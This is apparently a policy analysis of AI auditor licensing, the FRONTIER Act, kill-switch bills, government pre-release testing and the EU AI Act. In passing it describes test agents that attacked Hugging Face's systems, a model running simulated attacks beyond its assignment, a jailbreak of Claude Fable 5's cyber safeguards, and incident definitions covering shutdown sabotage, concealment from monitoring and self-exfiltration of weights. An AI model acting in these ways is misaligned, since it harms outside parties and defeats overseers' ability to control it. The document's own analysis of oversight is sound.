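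Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The laws regulate the people who carry out audits. As Mondaq points out, neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

AB 1405 applies to anyone who audits the controls that a company needs to comply with California law on AI. These auditors must register with the state's Government Operations Agency and keep their reports for at least ten years. An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not review its own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit.

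These independence rules look broader than those in Illinois, and a large consulting contract could disqualify an auditor. Licensed accounting firms automatically satisfy some of the requirements. An organisation may not need to register if it studies whether a model might escape human control but does not check compliance with any state law.

SB 813 creates an optional higher tier. The agency can designate an organisation that shows expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to measure them. A designated organisation must report every year on its methods, governance and funding.

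Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 May 2027 | The agency publishes the criteria for designation, eight months ahead of the deadline in SB 813 |
| 1 December 2027 | The agency sets up the register and begins registering auditors |
| 1 January 2029 | Unregistered auditors may no longer sell or conduct audits that AB 1405 covers |

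The order also called for advice on requiring large developers to host designated verifiers on site and to have their safety frameworks independently verified. Either requirement would make the optional tier compulsory, but would need new legislation.

SB 813 was originally much closer to a regulatory market. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verification, as the bill's source. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the official digest of each version. In the 2025 version, private bodies would have certified models under plans that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", and could have withdrawn the certificates. A certified developer would have had an advantage in court. The digest of the final law includes no certificates and no outcome that verifiers must achieve. California will therefore have licensed verifiers,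 but nobody will be required to hire one.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The federal bill is closer to Hadfield and Clark's design. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties as they grow:

| Developer | Size over the past 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents |
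| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The yearly auditor would do much the same job as in Illinois. The licensed verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate, including for models that the company uses only internally.

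A developer must exceed both figures to enter a tier, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would escape the framework, the audit and the verifier. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That limit seems a mistake, because better training methods may make smaller models and lower-spending laboratories dangerous.

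### The standard that verifiers would apply

Fathom (2026) describes the bill's single public standard as "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as mitigation good enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits a year, and the disaster its verifier fears would cost $1 trillion. If the verifier simply compares expected values, the model passes as long as the yearly chance of disaster is below 5 percent:

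$50 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.05

So a 4 percent annual chance of a trillion-dollar disaster would be acceptable. Many people would find that shocking, particularly as the benefits may go to the developer and its customers while outsiders suffer much of the harm. Under this reading, a more profitable model would be allowed to be more dangerous. A verifier could read "ensure" more strictly and demand a wide margin, but the bill doesn't say how wide.

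The result also depends heavily on the verifier's judgement. If five honest verifiers put the chance at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 percent, two would pass the model and three would not.

### How a verifier gets and loses its licence

An applicant would give the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests, its procedure for prescribing fixes, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

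The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the plan proved materially misleading, if the verifier seriously departed from it or lost its independence, or if its methods became obsolete. A verifier would also lose its licence if the models it verified fell short of the standard, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. That exception is well designed because it gives verifiers a reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to pad their reports with minor recommendations to protect themselves.

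Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold or edit a bad one before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier another seven to assess whether that response was adequate. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report this within a week. Officials could challenge redactions in the public version.

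The bill is weaker on what happens after a bad report. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to file a response, but the bill doesn't list falling short of the standard or ignoring a recommended fix as finable violations. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might cover these cases. Otherwise the government's main power would be an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom, which supports the bill, also wants officials to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

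The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first verifier with spare capacity received a licence, very large developers would have up to a year to meet the verification duty. If no suitable organisation applied, the duty would never begin. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers exist and how independent they are.

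### From the June draft to the November redraft

The sponsors changed the scheme considerably during 2026. Their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, gave the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation responsibility for licensing, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and licensed auditors would have checked every six months whether these developers were complying with their own safety plans. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the audit rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

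The July bill moved licensing to the Under Secretary, removed the expiry date, and separated the yearly audit from the verifier's broader judgement. Companies with $500 million in revenue may now need only the audit, because the verifier is reserved for the very largest companies.

Trahan released a summary of another redraft on 19 November. The change reported so far concerns preemption, and the full text was still unpublished ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 2 December the bill was still a proposal, with about a month left before it would lapse.

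### What a favourable verification is worth in court

A developer may want a verifier's approval even where no law requires it, because the approval could help if someone sues. A victim who sues for negligence must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A legislature can give the approval three different effects:

- A full liability shield ends the case, however careless the developer was.
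- A rebuttable presumption makes the court assume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.
- Mere evidence of care lets the judge or jury weigh the approval along with everything else.

The 2025 version of SB 813 contained a presumption in favour of certified models. In the law that Newsom signed, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so it appears to count only as evidence. It could also hurt the developer, because a victim's lawyer could use the report to show the jury that the auditor warned of a flaw and the company did nothing. The FRONTIER Act gives developers no protection from suits.

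Suppose a hospital sues a developer for $100 million and would have a 50 percent chance of winning if nobody had verified the model. The percentages in this example are invented.

| Effect of the approval | Hospital's chance of winning | Developer's expected loss | Value of the approval to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shield | 0% | $0 | $50 million |
| Presumption | 20% | $20 million | $30 million |
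| Mere evidence | 40% | $40 million | $10 million |

Giving verification a stronger legal effect would persuade more developers to volunteer for it, but it would also make a lenient verifier more valuable to them. A presumption is particularly hard on victims of AI systems, because most of the evidence they need to overcome it is in the developer's files. California's final rule offers developers a fairly weak incentive, which is sensible while nobody knows how good the verifiers will be.

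### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a threat to the safety of the public, and made deceptive promises about safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

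Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to give up profits from the allegedly risky practices and to introduce monitoring and secure test environments. He also seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), so the total depends on what counts as a violation.

Bonta mentioned 80 known incidents, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The penalty would be $200,000 if each incident were one violation, but $2.5 billion if a court instead counted each of a million misled customers as a violation.

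If a licensed verifier had approved GPT-5.6 Sol in June, before the attack, immunity from every kind of claim would have ended the case and the state's chance of getting a court to order safer testing. The presumption in the 2025 version of SB 813 would probably not have helped OpenAI, because it covered claims for personal injury or property damage, and Bonta is suing over nuisance and deception.

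The presumption would have mattered more if Hugging Face had sued for damage to its systems. Even then, lawyers could have argued about whether it applied, because the agents ran partly on an unreleased model that the verifier had not approved. If the approval were only evidence, OpenAI could cite it to show that it had taken care, and Bonta could answer that the verifier had examined the model but not the test environment that failed. An approval is therefore worth much more to an honest developer if the verifier has also examined how the company tests and uses its models internally, as the FRONTIER Act would require.

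### What insurers could add

An insurer loses money if it relies on a verifier that is too lenient. Suppose a developer buys $500 million of cover for damage to third parties, and a verifier estimates the yearly chance of a full claim at 2 percent. The insurer needs to charge at least $10 million a year to break even. If the true chance is 6 percent, it needs to charge $30 million, so an insurer that trusts the verifier and charges $10 million will lose an average of $20 million a year. The insurer therefore has a reason to check the verifier's work and to charge more when a developer chooses a verifier with a poor record.

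Oversight by insurers works best for moderate losses that happen often enough for insurers to learn from them, such as small cyberattacks. A catastrophe may not happen for decades, and most of the damage would not be covered. If a legislature fully shielded developers from liability, they would have little to insure against, and insurers would lose their reason to examine them closely.

### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

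Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would choose their own verifiers. Competition between verifiers is supposed to produce better methods, but a developer in a hurry may prefer a lenient one. Under Gujarat's old rules, factories also chose their own auditors, and many of the audits were false. The bill sets no limit on how long a developer could keep the same verifier, although the Under Secretary's conflict-of-interest rules might.

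Supporters rely heavily on the threat of losing a licence to keep verifiers honest. Suppose a verifier earns an extra $5 million a year by passing a developer it should fail, and would lose $50 million if it lost its licence. If only a disaster can expose the false pass, and the chance of one is 1 percent a year, the expected penalty is $500,000 a year, a tenth of the gain. The bill lets officials revoke a licence before any disaster, but they would first have to discover the leniency. If there were only two or three qualified verifiers, officials might also hesitate to act against one, because its clients would have few alternatives.

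The bill largely prevents victims from suing verifiers, although such lawsuits could help to discipline them. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over catastrophes caused by models it had assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that carelessly approved a model would owe nothing if the model then did $5 billion of damage to a power grid. Some protection is reasonable, since few non-profits would risk bankruptcy over one mistake, and they couldn't pay for a catastrophe anyway. But the bill could have made verifiers liable for gross negligence up to a fixed multiple of their fees, which would give them a reason to be careful without driving them away.

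Government re-checks are the most convincing reply. In the licence example, if officials had a second team repeat 20 percent of assessments and it caught half of the false passes in that sample, the expected penalty would rise to $5 million, equal to the gain. Repeating half of the assessments would raise it to $12.5 million. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, but it sets no minimum number and doesn't require a different verifier to do it.

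Both omissions would be cheap to fix. Five very large developers would produce ten regular reports a year. If each assessment cost $1 million, the low end of the estimate for a moderate-assurance audit, repeating a fifth of each would cost about $2 million a year. The June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years.

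## Government testing, approval before release and shutdown powers

A licensed verifier can report that a model is dangerous, but only a government can keep it off the market. Governments can hold separate powers to test a model, to forbid its release until it passes, and to stop it after release. British officials, for example, can test a model but can't prevent the developer from releasing it, even if they find that it attacks outsiders.

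In December 2026 the main governments hold these powers:

| | Test a model | Forbid release until it passes | Stop it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | With the developer's consent | No | Partly, through export controls |
| California | No | No | No, though a state report proposes it |
| United Kingdom | With the developer's consent | No | No specific power |
| European Union | Yes | No | Yes |
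| China | Yes, for public services | Yes, for public services | Yes, for public services |

The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's briefing *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). China comes closest to approval before release. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. But the assessment concentrates on illegal and politically sensitive content, which has little to do with dangerous capabilities such as hacking into a power station.

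### Testing by agreement

Taxpayers fund AISI, so it doesn't depend on developers' fees. But because Britain has no frontier AI statute, AISI can test only what developers agree to hand over. Developers have sometimes given it good access, including models with their filters switched off for cybersecurity tests. After a bad result, AISI can warn the developer and publish what it found, but when it reported GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on targets outside the model's assignment, OpenAI had no legal duty to change anything.

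The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works in much the same way. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it signs voluntary agreements to evaluate models before release, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, under a process that began in the Biden administration. CPO Magazine lists Google, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that had signed by June 2026. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

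On 2 June 2026 President Trump expanded this testing with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Companies may give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as frontier models, using a classified test of hacking ability that agencies had to develop by 1 August.

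The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. Developers still decide when to release a model, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), so a bad test result doesn't by itself delay a release. Its main use is to give the people who have to patch software a month's notice of what a model can attack. The White House described the purpose as securing critical infrastructure and the government's own networks.

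Thirty days leaves little time to find and fix serious flaws. If testers find one on day 25, defenders have five days to fix it before the model goes on sale, unless the developer chooses to wait. The order may also cover few models. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that it should apply only to a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability and not to incremental versions. But version numbers are a poor guide to hacking ability. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest simulated network roughly eight times as fast as GPT-6 Astra.

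### Fable 5 goes offline

On 12 June, ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any power to license models, the administration barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon had since found a way round some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and, in one case, got it to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026).

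The US government used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of goods such as advanced chips to foreigners. Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?* says this was the first time the government had applied them directly to an AI model. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*.

Anthropic then worked with the Commerce Department and CAISI on a fix. Anthropic left the model unchanged and added a filter that recognises the reported technique and sends the request to an older model. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. Citing Politico, The Geek reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to cooperate on future releases and report malicious activity. The June order had described cooperation as voluntary, but for Anthropic it became a condition of restoring access to the model.

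The episode shows that a government can stop a commercial model within hours, but also that export law is badly suited to the job. If Anthropic had been able to check users' citizenship, Fable 5 could have stayed available to all Americans, including criminals.

There was also no agreed test of whether the flaw justified the order. Anthropic argued that other models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws, and that companies could release almost nothing if they had to withdraw a model after every isolated jailbreak. The company has an obvious interest in this argument, but a rule against any successful jailbreak would ban every current model. Anthropic's own fix, a new filter, blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of test cases, according to the company. If the rate were exactly 99 percent and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 variations would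 still have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through.

Before the Fable 5 order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that officials with so much discretion could "weaponize" testing against companies they were clashing with, such as Anthropic, which was in a legal fight with the Pentagon (CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*). The reported reason for the order was a real security finding, and there is no public evidence that the dispute influenced it. But without written criteria, outsiders can't determine whether such an order is justified or vindictive.

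### The argument for approval before release

Written criteria are what an approval system would supply. Its supporters often point to medicines, which a company may not sell until a regulator has accepted the evidence from trials. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms are so large or so hard to reverse that compensation afterwards isn't enough.
2. Buyers and bystanders can't judge the danger, and the seller has a reason to understate it.
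3. Tests before sale can reveal the danger.
4. Waiting for the tests costs less than the harm they prevent.
5. So the seller should have to satisfy a regulator before it may sell.

Irreversible harm and poorly informed buyers are at least as much a problem with frontier models as with medicines. A dangerous drug mostly injures people who take it, while a model that helps someone release a pathogen could kill people who have never used AI. The objections are mostly about how much tests can reveal and what is lost by delaying a release.

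Drug trials have an agreed endpoint, the result that decides success or failure. Researchers might count heart attacks over five years among 10,000 patients, half of them on a placebo, and a regulator can compare the two groups. A general-purpose model has no such endpoint because it has millions of uses, and the skill that lets it repair one company's software also lets it break into another's. A regulator could still set narrow criteria, such as whether testers with a fixed budget can get a working attack past the safeguards. Approval would then cover only that danger, and the public would have to understand this limit.

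Models also change after approval. A pill contains the same compound that was tested in its trial, but a developer may adjust a model every week, and customers connect it to new tools. Medicine regulators handle a milder version of this problem by reviewing significant manufacturing changes. An AI regulator could likewise require new tests when a developer loosens a filter or gives the model access to more tools, but not when it corrects a chatbot's tone. Someone would have to decide which of the developers' many changes matter.

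Internal use is a more serious difficulty for a system of approval before release. An unapproved drug in a company's warehouse harms nobody, but an AI model can do harm before it is released. One of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was still unreleased at the time, so approval before release would have come too late. A regulator could instead require approval before a developer gives a new model internet access or lets it work on the company's own code. Officials would then be part of the research process and would need to make decisions within days. California already requires large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, according to a copy of SB 53, but this requirement does not give officials the power to block that use.

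Requiring approval before release would burden new companies more than established ones. Suppose a review costs $5 million and takes three months. A developer with $30 billion in revenue would barely notice the fee. A start-up that spends $10 million a month would need another $35 million before its first sale, $5 million for the review and $30 million to keep operating during it. Exempting small companies would also exempt those that build dangerous systems. Public funding of the tests would remove the fee, but start-ups would still have to cover their expenses during the review.

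The cost of delaying a release depends on what the model is worth. If a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year, a 30-day review postpones about $4.1 billion of them and a 90-day review about $12.3 billion. If the feared disaster would cost $1 trillion, the shorter review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least 0.41 percentage points, while the longer one must lower it by at least 1.23 points. These figures overstate the cost of delay, because people can keep using the previous model while they wait. Even a week's delay isn't worthwhile if the review finds nothing useful, so the case for delay depends on how good the tests are.

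Current tests don't seem good enough to support a general finding that a frontier model is safe, which is roughly what people expect from approval. They may be good enough to support a narrower power to object to a release on specific grounds. Under the American medicines law of 1938, a company could normally sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the regulator objected. An AI version could give officials 30 days to object on published grounds, such as a safeguard that testers had defeated, with a quick appeal to a court. If officials did nothing, the release would go ahead, so a slow agency couldn't block releases just by failing to act. This power still wouldn't cover developers' internal use of their models, and an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through.

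### SB 1047 and its return

California came close to a shutdown requirement in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Before training a large model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down fully. From 2026, they would also have needed a yearly outside audit and would have had to give the attorney general the unredacted report on request, according to the California Legislature's digest. Critics feared that the bill would stifle innovation and "squash" open-source AI, according to Time's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*.

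Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, quoted in a California Assembly analysis, he agreed that the state needed enforceable safeguards but objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He appointed experts to supply that evidence, and their report led to SB 53, which another Assembly analysis describes as "very light-touch".

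Two years after the veto, Newsom asked for proposals to revive the shutdown requirement. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links his change of mind to public alarm over the year's cyberattacks. His September order sought advice on a "kill switch" that an independent verification organisation would continually check for effectiveness, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

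SB 1047's shutdown switch would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI could already stop its own agents once it knew what they were doing. The bill's audits might have done more if an auditor had looked at how the company isolated its tests.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a federal version in July 2026. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cover a system if it took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and the company operating it offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

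The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and suspend risky accounts. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. An abrupt shutdown could itself do damage if a hospital or power company relied on the model.

The department could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition includes:

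- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
- a loss of control, such as a system obtaining its own weights without permission.

Officials could use the bill's emergency powers before anyone died, because concealment and loss of control count even if they cause no damage. But one of these events must happen first. If testers showed that a model could very probably take down a power grid, but no such event had happened yet, the bill would give the department no emergency power over the model.

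A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider a shutdown order, and the department would have five days to answer. The request would not suspend the order. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. It would have to preserve the model's weights and records so that investigators could work out what happened. Officials would verify the shutdown through an audit, inspection or other technical review.

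Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. A developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $82 million a day, so it could keep its model running and pay about a quarter of its revenue in fines. The maximum fine exceeds daily revenue only for companies that take in less than $7.3 billion a year. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, and few executives would ignore a judge. The fine therefore matters mostly in the days before a judge acts.

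Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends in early January. If the bill lapses, he will be in a better position to try again because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post, Broadband Breakfast reports.

### California's November report

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by California's Government Operations Agency, goes further than the federal bill in several ways. Gillian Hadfield, the scholar behind regulatory markets, was one of its four outside advisers. The state would set baseline standards for developers, and licensed verifiers would turn them into tests. Independent testing would cover training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Regulators would receive the verifiers' unredacted findings, UA.News reports. If the state's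 standards were stricter, a developer could no longer pass by following a weak framework of its own.

The emergency power would apply when there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, it would let officials act before an incident. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, though a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Afterwards the state's emergency office would investigate and update its guidance.

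The developer would have to try to contain a problem first, and the state would step in if the developer failed or refused. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes containment plans that companies would prepare with their cloud providers. The plans would cover training runs, autonomous agents and public access. Independent specialists would regularly check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. These checks are sensible because an untested shutdown switch may fail when a company needs it.

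The most novel proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The report would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and let the state cap that amount. Disclosure seems clearly worthwhile because, as Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* points out, much of the best information about this research stays inside companies.

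A cap on automated AI research would be hard to write. If it applied only to research "without human input", a company could avoid it by having an employee approve each design. If it covered all AI assistance, it would restrict an engineer who asks a model to fix a spreadsheet. A limit on computing power would be easier to measure but would weaken as AI agents got more research out of each chip. Suppose a company may use 20,000 chips for automated research, and the amount of research its agents do per chip doubles every year. After three years, the same chips would do eight times as much research. Officials would have to revise the cap regularly and decide whether it applied to a Californian company's computers in Texas.

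None of this is law. CalMatters reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority", but the promise as reported does not mention the cap.

### An incident during an internal test

The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the attack that drew so much attention to it, because its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is testing in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Some exclusion is necessary, because developers would have a reason to do less of this testing if they had to report every failure they provoked.

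The attack on Hugging Face began inside a structured test. Homeland Security could argue that the bill's exclusion for testing ended when the agents reached a real company's systems, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". OpenAI could reply that the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing". The bill also covers only technology that a company offers to others, which included GPT-5.6 Sol but probably not the unreleased model that took part.

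The bill may have this gap because it was drafted before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The draft on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, and he introduced the bill two days after the disclosure with the exclusion still in it. The department could fix part of the problem itself, because the bill tells it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year. It has no such power over the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to change that. Congress could limit the exclusion to conduct that affects no person or system outside the test. Developers could then provoke a model freely in a sealed environment, but would have to report it if the model got out.

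California's proposals are better suited to this case. Newsom's September order named the Hugging Face attack as the kind of incident the state should cover, and the November report would shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. But a shorter deadline helps only after somebody notices the incident. In AISI's own testing incident, noticing the problem took days and stopping it took about an hour, so better monitoring would have saved far more time than a faster shutdown order.

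### A model that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer can close its own service and take down the official download page, but it can't shut down copies that other people have saved. The California report acknowledges this difficulty, according to Al Bayan. SB 1047 dealt with it by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, which was fair to developers but left the public exposed to risks from all the other copies.

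The Kill Switch Act would probably not cover many open-weight developers. A company that gives its model away may never earn $500 million from it, and the bill exempts anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Homeland Security would have to consider how companies distribute their weights when it updated the definitions, but a broader definition couldn't give developers control over other people's computers.

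Removing a safeguard is also much easier when the model runs on the attacker's machine. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by placing a filter between the user and the model, which someone running a private copy could leave out. Anthropic said other models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its Kimi models. If Anthropic was right, the American order took one product away from its customers for nearly three weeks while a model with the same narrow ability remained available to anyone.

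A threshold of $100 million in computing costs is also likely to miss nearly all specialised AI tools for biology. BISI reports that 23 percent of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 percent of those are fully open source. Only 3 percent of 375 biology tools have any safeguards.

After a model is published, governments can still order cloud companies not to run it, which helps if the model is too large for ordinary computers. If open models reach a given ability a year after the best closed ones, governments can also stop a closed model to give defenders up to a year to repair the software it could attack.

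The case for requiring approval in advance is therefore strongest when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, because a refusal cannot work afterward. But refusing also does more harm than it would for a closed model, because outside researchers can study open weights without asking a company's permission, and small firms can build on them without paying a rival. A regulator could test a model with its safeguards removed, and forbid publication only if the model crossed a written threshold for biological or cyber danger. The developer could still sell access through a monitored service. However, an American refusal does not bind a developer in another country, and Americans could download that developer's weights as soon as it published them.

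## The European Union: law that relies on technical standards

The European Union regulates AI mainly as a product. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the same method as EU rules on toys and machinery. Legislators write broad requirements, standards bodies work out the technical detail, and in many cases the maker itself declares that its product complies. Providers of general-purpose models, including frontier models, have separate duties and a single regulator, the AI Office of the European Commission (the EU's executive).

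### From a legal requirement to a technical standard

The product rules are strictest for "high-risk" AI systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Legislators deliberately kept the requirements for these systems abstract, as *Making digital regulation work* (2025) explains. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is different for a medical scanner than for a program that filters job applications.

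The technical detail comes in five steps:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that lists the legal requirements to cover.
2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two bodies whose members are national standards organisations, writes a draft.
3. The national members comment and vote on it.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the final text.
5. The Commission checks the text and cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

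A standard written at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard, and the citation gives it legal effect. A company that follows it then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the Act. Companies may use another method, but they must then convince the authorities that it satisfies the law.

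EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to get this far. The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, so it took 41 months to get from the request to legal effect. EN 18286 is a process standard that covers how a company governs, documents and controls its AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Companies couldn't simply use the older ISO/IEC 42001, because it doesn't match the Act's list of duties, as BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) points out.

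The presumption covers only what the standard covers. A company that follows EN 18286 can presume that its quality management is lawful, but not that its software is accurate or treats women fairly.

### Hiring software, step by step

Suppose a start-up sells software that scores job applications and passes the best ones to a recruiter. From 2 December 2027, the start-up would have to follow this procedure.

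The start-up first works out whether its software is high-risk. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but a company can claim an exemption for a system that poses no significant risk, such as one that only converts CVs to a standard format. It must then record its reasons, register the system in an EU database and show its assessment to the authorities on request, whereas employers in New York City could decide without telling anyone that the bias audit law didn't apply to them. Systems that profile people don't qualify for the exemption, so software that scores applicants would almost certainly count as high-risk.

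Next, the start-up has to assess the risks, check its training data for bias, keep logs, test accuracy and make sure that a person can oversee the system. Checking for bias can require information about applicants that the company isn't normally allowed to use, such as their ethnic origin. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, keeps an exception for bias checks and extends it to more companies. A company may use such sensitive data if no other data will do, and must delete it afterwards.

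The start-up then carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. For hiring software, the start-up does this itself. It checks its quality management, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements and confirms that it built the system as those documents describe. Finally, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the product.

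The AI Act doesn't require an outsider to examine the software before an employer buys it. In this respect it is weaker than New York City's law, which requires an independent auditor. But the Act covers much more than one measure of bias, and authorities can order a product off the market if it doesn't comply. That threat is credible only if they have the staff to check products. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point.

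### When an outside body must check

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The company |
| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | The company, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise an outside body |
| AI used as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires |

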